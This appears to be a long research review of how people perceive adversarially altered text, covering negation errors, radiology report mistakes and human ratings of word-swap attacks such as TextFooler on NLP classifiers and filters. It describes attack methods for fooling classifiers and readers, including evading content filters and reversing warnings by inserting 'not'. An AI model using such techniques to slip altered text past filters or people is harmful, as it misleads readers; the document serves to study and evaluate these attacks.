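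Huang and Staub suggest that readers may correct the error too quickly for it to interrupt their eye movements. In "The boy on sat the school bus", a reader might recognise "on" and then "sat" before fitting either into the sentence, and could then choose the order that makes sense. Fang argues instead that these readers misperceive the sentence, so they never have an accurate version to correct. Levy's version of the theory already allows for this, since it treats the reader's perception as unreliable.

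The eye movements suggest that someone who misses an error feels no difficulty that would prompt a second look, but the movements don't show which explanation is right.

### Why "not" is a different case

All the errors in the detection table make a sentence ungrammatical, so an attentive enough reader could find them all without knowing anything about the subject. "The drug is not safe for children" is grammatical, so the reader has to judge it mainly by plausibility, meaning how well the claim fits the rest of the text and what the reader already knows.

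Readers can notice the effect of one missing function word if the result is absurd enough. The 2026 experiment also included sentences like "Tom tossed the ball his dog", from which the researchers had removed "to". This is grammatical, but it means that Tom threw his dog to the ball. Readers objected to 70.3% of such sentences, over three times the rate for the verb errors in the same session. The claim that a drug isn't safe for children is plausible, so it doesn't give readers this cue.

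We also can't assume that readers overlook "not" as easily as "the". The results for "one one" show that readers can be much less likely to miss another three-letter word. Adding or removing "not" can change a sentence's message far more than adding or removing "the" usually does.

Text-change experiments come closer to a direct test. A participant reads a sentence, then reads it again with one word possibly changed, and says whether the two were identical. Søby and colleagues summarise that people notice changes to main verbs and demonstratives such as "this" more than changes to auxiliaries and articles, and that they notice changes more when the word is in focus, the part of the sentence that carries its main point. They mention no test with "not" in their summary. Readers might miss a changed "not" because it is a short grammatical word like an auxiliary, or notice it because it often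 carries the point of the sentence. Participants in these experiments also have a recent memory of the original, which someone reading an altered leaflet or news story doesn't have.

There is therefore little evidence on whether readers notice a single "not" added to or removed from an ordinary sentence. The two closest lines of research are on a much more complicated sentence and on errors in medical reports.

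### A sentence that most people read backwards

"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people should ignore head injuries, but most readers take it as the opposite advice. Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2020), in *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?*, call this the strongest and most persistent linguistic illusion known to the field. Replacing "ignored" with "treated" reverses the literal meaning, so that it matches what most people thought the original meant. Most readers would therefore take the same advice from both versions.

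Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, asked 58 people to rate how much sense such sentences made, on a scale from 1 to 7. They used 32 sets of four sentences on different topics, with these average ratings:

| Type of sentence | Literally sensible? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored | Yes | 5.70 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | No | 4.54 |
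| No head injury is too severe to be ignored | No | 4.09 |
| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored | No | 3.17 |

The illusion was stronger when the message people read into the sentence was easier to believe. Another group strongly agreed that people should treat head injuries no matter how trivial they are (6.61 out of 7), but agreed much less that people should abandon artificial ingredients no matter how harmless they are (3.09). Across the 32 topics, the more this group agreed with the message, the more sensible the first group found the corresponding "No … too …" sentence. The formula predicts this pattern, with agreement as a proxy for P(intended).

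For the other term, Zhang and colleagues needed a plausible slip. They first tried a missing or extra "not", as in "too trivial to not be ignored", but this didn't fit the results of a comprehension experiment. They suggest that people rarely mean to say anything with so many negatives. A better candidate was writing "too trivial to be ignored" instead of "so trivial as to be ignored", which people rated as fairly likely (5.24 out of 7). Readers therefore don't seem to mentally add or remove a "not" in the best-known case of reversing a sentence's meaning.

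Other researchers doubt that readers are correcting a slip. *The Principle of Least Effort and Comprehension of Spoken Sentences* (2021) attributes the illusion to shallow processing, in which people get a quick impression of the meaning and stop there if it makes sense. Better working memory doesn't seem to help much. In Paape and colleagues' experiments, people who had it slowed down more at the negative words but were no less likely to fall for the illusion.

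On either explanation, people can take a sentence to mean what they already believe, even when it says the opposite. It is unclear how far this extends to "The drug is not safe for children". The head injury sentence combines "no", "too", "trivial" and "ignored", each of which makes the meaning harder to track. A single "not" is much easier to follow, so people would probably miss one less often than the illusion suggests.

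### A missing "no" in medical reports

Radiologists often dictate their reports to speech recognition software and then correct the text themselves. Du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, examined 300 such reports that radiologists at a South African hospital had already edited and signed. They found errors in 77 (25.6%), and in 29 (9.6%) the errors could have confused a doctor or affected a patient's treatment. When typists transcribed the dictation and radiologists checked it, errors remained in 28 of 300 reports and were clinically significant in 7. Four years later, with the software in routine use, 24.3% of 300 new dictated reports still contained errors.

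Du Toit and colleagues give "intracranial haemorrhage" in place of "no intracranial haemorrhage" as an example of a missing word that could have serious consequences. Losing the "no" changes a finding of no bleeding inside the skull into a finding of bleeding. The paper doesn't give the number of errors that were missing negatives. Any such review may also miss some of them, because a report that has lost a "no" often still makes sense. A reviewer without the recording or the scan would need some other clue, such as a recommendation that didn't fit the finding.

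Unlike ordinary readers, the radiologists in these cases knew what they had meant to say. That should make a wrong "no" easier to catch, although it may also lead them to see what they expect. Radiologists tend to underestimate how often they make errors, too. In an earlier study that du Toit and colleagues cite, most radiologists in a department estimated their own error rate at below 10%, while the department's actual rate was 22%.

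Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested how well radiologists find errors in other people's reports. They gave three radiologists 300 reports from a Chinese hospital, each with at least one error that two senior colleagues had confirmed. The radiologists saw only the text. They found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, taking about a minute per report. The language model Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96%, taking about six seconds per report. The human figures don't count errors that a radiologist spotted but put in the wrong category, so the share they noticed may have been higher.

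One of the five categories, "inconsistency", includes reports that describe a clear fracture line and then conclude that there is no definite fracture. It also includes other kinds of contradiction, and Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for negation. Qwen3 raised more false alarms in this category than in any other. Across the hospital's 95,582 reports, it detected 93% of the inconsistencies, but a quarter of its flags were wrong.

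A radiology report states its main findings twice, in the description and in the conclusion, so if an edit reverses only one statement, a careful reader can notice the conflict without seeing the original. A medicine label may state a short warning only once, which leaves the reader nothing else on the label to check it against.

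## Do people judge that altered text still means the same?

Many alterations are harder to judge than an added "not", because an attack may replace several words with near-synonyms. Researchers therefore show altered texts to groups of people, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers ask.

### Choosing the question

In the simplest kind of study, people see only the altered text and choose its task label. A text can keep its label when its meaning changes, so researchers testing whether meaning is preserved need to show people both the original and the altered text.

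*Elephant in the Room* asked paid online workers both kinds of question about reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The workers read a review beside its altered version and answered "Is snippet B a good paraphrase of snippet A?" with yes, somewhat or no. They also judged sentiment from the altered text alone, and could answer "cannot tell". That option matters when an attack produces nonsense, because someone who must choose between two labels will guess correctly about half the time.

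With a word-swapping version of HotFlip at the stronger of two attack settings, people's answers matched the original sentiment 57% of the time, but they judged the altered text a good paraphrase only 13% of the time. The original and altered texts still shared most of their words.

The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues object to asking people how "similar" two texts are, because sentences that differ by only a few words look similar even when they say different things. Someone could reasonably call the two drug sentences "highly similar", since all but one of their letters match. The question therefore favours attacks that change few words. It is the easiest question to use, because Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where researchers pay people for small tasks, offers a ready-made form with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

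Morris and colleagues instead asked people how much they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They don't report comparing the two wordings on the same texts, so it is unclear how much the word "similar" inflates scores.

Long texts can inflate scores too. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, argue that people comparing two long documents that differ in a few words won't check the details and will tend to call them similar. They recommend showing people the passages that changed.

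Finally, researchers have to decide which answers count as a pass. Morris and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree") and proposed a minimum average of 4, so that people on average at least agree that the meaning is the same. This works for a single pair of texts, but an average over many pairs can pass even if one text's meaning is reversed. If people gave nine altered texts 4.5 each and gave a tenth, reversed text 1, the average would be 4.15, still above the minimum.

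### Two synonym attacks

TextFooler replaces the words that most affect a classifier's answer with supposed synonyms until the answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people give the text. According to a survey of attack papers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, TextFooler's human evaluation had two participants. Among the other surveyed papers that reported how many people evaluated their attacks, most had between three and 20.

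Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that use different search methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack (from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*). For each combination of attack and dataset, they chose 100 successful alterations and collected ten ratings per alteration. Participants saw the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted.

The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below the proposed threshold of 4. The judges often disagreed about individual texts. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

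Some of the words TextFooler chose as synonyms were opposites of the originals, or close to it. In ten randomly selected film-review sentences, the attack replaced "impossible" with "conceivable" in one and "beautifully" with "terribly" in another. In a further example, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many people would probably agree with the new label.

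### Requiring the meaning to survive

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to build a stricter version of TextFooler. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between the two words' vectors from 0.5 to 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated texts at five cut-offs for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because people on average agreed that the meaning had survived at that value. They also added a grammar checker.

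The table compares the original attack with the stricter one.

| Texts | Average agreement that meaning survived: original → stricter | Attack success rate: original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Inference pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
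| Inference pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Removing only that limit raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the sentence cut-off raised it to between 23% and 45%. Removing only the grammar checker made almost no difference.

Looser checks also explain why TextFooler had seemed better than GeneticAttack at finding adversarial examples. Under the same checks, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, but it needed far more attempts. A success rate therefore means little unless one knows how strictly the attack had to preserve meaning.

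The cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.98 apply to replaced words. An inserted "not" has no original word to be compared with, so only the sentence cut-off could block it. People chose that cut-off by rating synonym swaps. Some encoders give a sentence and its negation a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

These success rates are now mainly of historical interest. They describe attacks from 2018 and 2019 on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and they don't measure how easily such edits would fool a current model. The human ratings remain more relevant because they concern the altered texts themselves.

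### Why the synonyms fail

Hauser and colleagues studied individual word swaps made by four attacks on BERT. For each attack, they showed people 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within an 11-word window of the original text. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Source of new words | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps in context rated 5 or higher |
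|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 meant "Somewhat Agree". BAE had the lowest ratings even though it required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936. Across all the attacks, though, people were more likely to accept swaps with higher similarity scores. Hauser and colleagues criticise the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.98 because they also rule out many acceptable swaps.

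BERT-Attack and BAE choose replacement words that fit the surrounding text, but a word that fits can still change the meaning. For example, "wonderful" and "terrible" fit equally well in "The film was ___".

PWWS has a different problem. It ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses, as Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", so "commend" is a possible replacement. But WordNet also lists "urge", a synonym for "recommend" when it means giving advice, and "I highly urge it" makes little sense. This problem fits the sharp drop in PWWS's ratings when people saw the swaps in context.

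Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee also examined three other ways of generating candidates, with 30 candidates for each word. On average, each list of 30 contained between 0.08 and 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. The two methods that used BERT also sometimes produced antonyms.

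These figures may be too pessimistic, because they rely on a program that guesses each word's sense, sometimes wrongly, and on WordNet's synonym lists, which may omit good replacements. But people also gave low ratings to the same kinds of swap, which suggests that the figures are broadly right.

Attacks usually replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues also estimated how often a whole altered text keeps its meaning. If q is the share of swaps that people accept and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that make i swaps, their estimate is

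P(meaning kept) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of keeping its meaning after one swap, about 6% after two, and about 1.4% after three. After averaging over the number of swaps each attack made, they estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's preserved meaning.

The formula assumes that each swap is independent of the others, which isn't true. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, because people are probably less willing to accept a text with several changes, even when each one seems fine by itself. But their standard is also strict, since a text with ten swaps fails if people reject just one, even if the main message is intact.

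### Nine attacks and 378 participants

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* is the largest of these studies of altered text, with 378 participants. The researchers ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers trained on three collections of film and business reviews. Each participant labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. Participants later saw four other altered texts beside their originals and rated whether each still meant the same as its original, choosing from "No" (1), "Somehow" (2), "Almost" (3) and "Yes" (4).

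| Attack | Expected label given | Average meaning score (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | – |

People gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the expected one, the figure the researchers emphasise. People also disagreed with the expected label for 11.22% of the unaltered texts, perhaps because some reviews were ambiguous or participants made mistakes. The attacks therefore account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

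Even that is an estimate, because the altered texts weren't made from the unaltered ones. Attacks normally start from texts that the classifier labels correctly, and these may be clearer than average. If people would have labelled more than 88.78% of the originals correctly, the attacks lowered people's accuracy slightly more than the comparison suggests.

Results differed greatly between attacks, which the average doesn't show. For FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA, the researchers found no significant difference from unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, people did only slightly better than chance at telling "positive" from "negative".

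Meaning scores were low even for attacks that rarely changed the label people gave. People gave the expected label to 86.8% of Kuleshov's texts, far more than for PWWS, but both attacks had an average meaning score of 2.09. No attack reached an average of 3, the score for text that "almost" preserved the meaning. Native speakers gave lower meaning scores than people with limited English, so the choice of participants can affect the result.

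The number of altered words did not predict whether people gave the expected label, although texts with more altered words had lower meaning scores. One explanation is that a single swap, such as "awful" for "great", can change a review's sentiment, while a series of poor synonyms can blur its details without making it sound more positive or negative. FGA and IGA had the highest meaning scores, but this may be partly because they could alter at most 20% of the words, while texts from other attacks had up to 40% altered.

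All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and the study covered only attacks that replace words. The researchers caution that people might respond differently to insertions and deletions. The results therefore don't show how people would rate a sentence with an added "not".

### Attacks written by people

People might choose better synonyms than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to fool a film-review classifier by replacing individual words. After three practice tasks, participants received real reviews and had to preserve their meaning and grammar. They could see how much each word affected the classifier's output, and they saw the new output after every change.

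The human attackers fooled the classifier with 48.8% of 170 reviews. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews on a five-point scale, without seeing the originals. Only 58% of the successful human attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four programs. Among the human attempts that failed to fool the classifier, 90% kept it.

In many of the human "successes", then, the classifier changed its answer because the review's sentiment had changed. Only about 28% of the attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment (48.8% × 58%). The feedback may have encouraged participants to change the sentiment, because they could see which edits moved the classifier towards the wrong answer, and replacing the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion was an obvious way to do that.

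The study also includes a review that kept its label even though a one-word edit reversed one of its sentences. The original called a film "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen, and TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest". People still gave the altered review an average sentiment rating of 1.0, the most negative score possible. They had read the full review, and the rest of it must have been negative enough to outweigh the changed word. Researchers who checked only labels would count this as a perfect adversarial example.

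### One attack, six results

Several of these studies included TextFooler, so its results show how much the method of asking matters. The bracketed percentages in the last column give each average's position on its scale, from 0% (bottom) to 100% (top).

| Study | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | Sentiment, from the altered text alone | 93% kept |
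| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Sentiment, from the altered text alone | 85.9% kept |
| *Elephant in the Room* | Whether it was a good paraphrase of the original | 74% "yes" |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether the highlighted changes preserved the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 (57%) |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Whether the altered text preserved the meaning | 2.47 out of 4 (49%) |
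| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap preserved the meaning of a short fragment | 3.47 out of 7 (41%) |

TextFooler looks best when people judge only sentiment, and worst when they examine a single swap closely. The studies also used different texts and classifiers. In *Elephant in the Room*, the attack could change at most seven words and only had to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 70%, so it probably made fewer bad swaps. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the disagreement about whether TextFooler preserves meaning comes from different definitions of success.

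### High scores, low human ratings

A 2024 competition also showed a gap between automatic scores and people's judgments. Teams tried to fool classifiers that detect misinformation, and the organisers ranked the teams using the benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, which combines a character score with a score for meaning. Annotators also judged whether each text in a sample of the altered texts preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense.

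*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the entries. The attack can delete words or replace them with ones that a language model predicts. Annotators judged that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all the sampled texts came from attacks on a single fact-checking classifier. For that classifier, the automatic scores averaged 0.84 for similarity of meaning and 0.97 for similarity of characters, where 1 means no change.

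Fazla and colleagues suspect that many of the changes in meaning came from predicted words that were opposites of the originals, and that much of the nonsense came from deletions. One altered text said that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants" instead of "stopped being together". The attack probably also inflated the meaning score, because it generated several successful versions of each text and kept the one that BLEURT, the model that computes the score, rated closest to the original.

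*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports a similar result: annotators judged that 11% of the team's altered texts preserved the meaning. The team objects that annotators judged each text as a whole, so one altered sentence could lead them to reject a text that otherwise said the same as before. The automatic score does differ from the annotators' judgments in this way, but that doesn't make it a better guide for fact-checking, where a single altered sentence can decide whether a claim is true.

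### Filtering by label

Researchers also use human judges to remove bad texts from a collection before testing models on it. For *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a set of altered texts covering several language tasks, five annotators labelled each text, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original text's label.

They describe this as a way to ensure that the texts keep their "semantic content", but it tests only the label. The earlier sentence about the weather, in which "great" becomes "bad" but the label stays the same, would pass.

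Some recent papers use a language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026), which presents a new word-swapping attack, used GPT-4o to check whether altered texts still deserved their original labels. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences correctly. After alteration, the share with a consistent label was between 61% and 66% for the five attacks compared. This suggests that changed labels are still a serious problem for such attacks, but the check doesn't measure how many of the remaining texts kept their full meaning.

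*Q-FAKER* (2025) asked a model about meaning, but its instructions defined meaning preservation as whether the two texts have "similar meanings", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues had warned against in 2020. The model also had to choose the better of two altered texts. These comparisons, which covered attacks on 166 texts, could show which attack changed the meaning less, but not whether either attack preserved it.

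Other researchers assume that the meaning survives. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests language models as judges of long answers, says that TextFooler's word swaps preserve the original meaning and shouldn't affect an answer's quality. If a swap turned "impossible" into "conceivable" in a factual answer, a good judge should change its rating, and the test would wrongly count the change as a weakness.

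By contrast, *perturber* checked each kind of edit separately. A model judge classified every question with altered formatting as keeping its meaning, but only 74% of those with word-level edits. This is a reason to be more careful with words than with spacing or punctuation, although the model might have missed some reversals.

### Misspellings, and a study that included negation

People tolerate misspellings much better than replaced words. In the study of misspelled news stories described earlier, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that median accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. The drop of about 17 points for word replacements isn't directly comparable, because those texts were reviews and people judged sentiment instead of topic. Still, readers can usually work out the original word from a typo, which they may not be able to do when a wrong word leaves the sentence grammatical.

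In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) showed 20 people original texts beside versions with one to three small errors. The errors were misspellings, changed capital letters, repeated words, wrong verb forms or changed verb tenses. Each person judged 30 altered texts and, on average, found 94% of them understandable and the same in meaning as the originals.

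That figure includes some edits that can change a sentence's meaning. Changing "is" to "was" may not matter much in a question about why tennis players call zero "love", but changing "The drug is safe for children" to "The drug was safe for children" suggests that it may no longer be safe. Moradi and Samwald chose these edits because they didn't expect them to affect the tasks in their experiments, which is a weaker requirement than preserving meaning in general.

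In the second part of the study, each person judged 20 texts with riskier edits. Some texts had a word deleted or the word order changed, some had words replaced with synonyms, and some had a "not" added or removed. People judged 39% of the altered texts still meaningful and consistent with their task label, 12% meaningful but in need of a new label, and 49% no longer meaningful.

This is rare evidence of how people judge texts with an added or removed "not", but Moradi and Samwald combined the results for all four kinds of edit. Much of the nonsense probably came from deletions and changes in word order, since adding "not" to a verb usually leaves a sensible sentence. The 12% may include film reviews whose sentiment had been reversed.

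Also, because the question was about labels, some of the 39% may have meant something quite different from the original. One edit in the study added "not" to "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" The answer is still a planet, so a system that sorts questions by type should give the new question the same label, but the correct answer is now any planet except Mars.

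## Do people notice that a text has been altered?

Ordinary readers see only the altered text and must decide from it whether to trust it. Several studies have measured how often readers become suspicious and which words they suspect. Researchers disagree, though, about whether an attacker needs to avoid suspicion.

### When does an attacker need to hide the change?

Many researchers have assumed that attackers always need their changes to go unnoticed. In 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argued that a practical attack needs changes people can't perceive, because readers and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax. In 2023, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* still called imperceptibility necessary.

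Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject the assumption that changes must go unnoticed when the target is a content filter. Someone posting abuse on a filtered website wants to get past the filter and convey the abuse, and neither goal requires the post to look untouched. In their example, a real attacker puts a space in the middle of a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end. Readers can see the tampering but still understand the message. The synonym attack PWWS instead replaces "place" with "topographic" and "toaster" with "wassailer", and the message is lost. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, keeping the message and needing few attempts above small changes and fluent wording.

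Chen and colleagues limit this argument to security. Researchers who use altered texts as extra training data, for example, may need high-quality texts with small changes. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024) puts more weight on such cases. A fake review must get past a filter and then persuade customers, who will ignore it if it looks machine-altered. A phishing email must fool both a spam filter and a person, who may have learned to look for errors in a security course. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* gives the example of a fake news story that got past a detector after an attack changed some of its words. The new version mentions a "Donald Hobo", so few readers would believe it.

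The two sides mostly describe different attackers. Abuse can hurt its target even when the spelling is strange, but a phishing email works only if the reader thinks it is genuine. Reversing the meaning of someone else's text is more like phishing. A person who changes "now safe" to "not safe" in a medicine leaflet needs readers to believe the manufacturer wrote the altered wording.

### Altered or not?

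Morris and colleagues showed people an even mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. People answered correctly 69.2% of the time for TextFooler's alterations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 58.8% for a stricter version of the attack, which the researchers had built to preserve meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants suspected alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

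The figures of 69.2% and 60.33% measure different things. The first is the share of all answers that were correct, including answers about originals. The second is the share of altered texts that people suspected, known as the hit rate. The share of originals that people wrongly suspected is the false alarm rate. Tonni and colleagues summarise the first study as people having "correctly nominated 69.2% as suspicious", which a reader could easily mistake for a hit rate. When we compare like with like, the two studies agree closely:

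| | Morris and colleagues (TextFooler) | *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (nine attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 57.0% | 60.3% |
| False alarm rate | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Correct answers in an even mix | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.07 | 1.05 |

The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Suppose that every text seems odd to some degree, and that altered texts seem odder on average. A reader calls a text altered if its oddness exceeds some personal threshold. If oddness follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of text, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

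d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formula corrects for how suspicious a reader is. A wary reader might suspect 84% of altered texts and 50% of originals, while a trusting reader suspects 50% of altered texts and 16% of originals. The wary reader catches many more altered texts, but both have a d′ of about 1. They can tell the texts apart equally well and differ only in how readily they suspect a change.

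For the two studies, the calculation gives

- Morris and colleagues: z(0.570) − z(0.186) = 0.18 − (−0.89) = 1.07
- *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*: z(0.6033) − z(0.2143) = 0.26 − (−0.79) = 1.05.

A d′ of 0 would mean that people couldn't tell altered texts from originals at all. With a d′ of 1.05, someone who saw one text of each kind would pick the altered one about 77% of the time. These values are approximate because they were calculated from the pooled answers of people who probably had different thresholds for calling a text altered, and pooling such answers tends to lower d′.

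Morris and colleagues report only overall accuracy for the stricter attack. That accuracy, 58.8%, corresponds to a d′ of at least 0.44, so the attack's rules for preserving meaning and grammar probably also made the changes much harder to spot.

Raw percentages can also make one group of readers look more skilled than another. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% in the other two groups, native speakers and people with limited English. The paper describes this as higher accuracy but doesn't compare these figures with each group's false alarm rate, so the professional group may have been more suspicious of all texts, altered or not.

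Finally, half of the texts in these tests were altered, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. When people in Morris and colleagues' study called a text altered, they were right about 75% of the time. If only one text in 100 were altered, readers with the same hit and false alarm rates would be right about 3% of the time:

(0.01 × 0.57) / (0.01 × 0.57 + 0.99 × 0.186) ≈ 0.03.

Such readers would soon learn that their suspicions were nearly always wrong, and might stop acting on them.

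### Finding the altered words

A reader may sense that something is wrong with a text without knowing which words were altered. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* therefore measured detectability, the share of altered words that people could point out. Participants identified 45.28% of the altered words in texts they had already called computer-altered. When told how many words had changed in other altered texts, they identified 52.38%.

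The first figure leaves out every altered text that the reader believed was genuine. If we count the reader as finding nothing in those texts, the share of altered words found falls to roughly 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. The second figure covers both suspected and unsuspected texts, but readers knew the number of changes, which is a big hint. For comparison, someone choosing at random would have found roughly a fifth of the altered words, since the attacks had altered up to 40% of the words.

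People suspected texts altered by the BERT-Attack and Kuleshov attacks equally often (63.9%). In the texts they suspected, however, they found 57.6% of the words that Kuleshov had changed but only 30.3% of those that BERT-Attack had changed. BERT-Attack's replacements fit the surrounding text, which may make them harder to single out.

Suspicion was strongly linked to clarity. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is not far above the 21.43% of original texts they suspected. They were also more suspicious of texts with more altered words.

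The results for grammar are puzzling. According to the paper, people suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. They also reported fewer errors in texts with more altered words, although an automatic checker found more errors in those texts. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected grammar rules, so "yes" should have meant that there were no errors, but the analysis may have swapped "yes" and "no". If so, the results would show that bad grammar does make people suspicious, as one would expect.

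Whether readers notice an alteration also depends on whether they can compare the text with the original. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studied attacks on language models that review scientific papers, gave people a clean paper and an altered one and asked which was which. In another task, people saw one altered paper, were told the type of attack, and highlighted the paragraph that looked most tampered with. Synonym swaps were hard to detect even for readers who knew about the attack, while stray punctuation was easy to notice when readers could compare the paper with a clean version.

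### Degrees of suspicion

Yes-or-no answers about whether a text has been altered don't distinguish mild doubt from certainty. Tonni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which could be an ordinary typo. Another attack, TextFooler, changed "graced" to "complied", "realism" to "lifelike", and "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies". A reader might forgive the first version but would probably doubt the second.

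The researchers asked people to rate sentences from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). They used 603 original sentences from film reviews and four altered versions of each. Nobody saw two versions of the same sentence. The average rating was 2.05 for originals and 2.42 for altered sentences, so on average even the altered sentences were rated on the "human" side of the midpoint.

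Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating for only 43 of them. Random ratings in the same overall proportions would have produced agreement on about 25. The raters therefore shared some sense of what looks suspicious, but not much. Three native speakers recruited from the researchers' colleagues did no better, agreeing on four of 75 sentences.

The share of texts that count as suspicious depends on the cutoff on the scale. The table lists four possible cutoffs and the d′ for each.

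| Ratings that count as suspicious | Originals | Altered sentences | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 0.49 |
| 4 or 5 | 17% | 27% | 0.34 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 24% | 36% | 0.36 |
| 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 61% | 71% | 0.26 |

Tonni and colleagues call the 27% figure "ridiculously low" and say that the loosest cut agrees better with the 60.33% in the earlier survey. But at that cut people also "suspected" 61% of the originals, nearly three times the earlier survey's rate, so the agreement applies only to hits. None of the four cuts gives a d′ close to 1.05, and the strictest cut gives the highest value. That would make sense if the attacks left a minority of sentences glaringly odd and most of the rest looking normal.

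The four kinds of alteration also differed:

| Alteration | Average rating | d′ (counting 4 and 5 as suspicious) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | – |
| GeneticAttack (a faster version) | 2.23 | 0.16 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 0.15 |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 0.43 |
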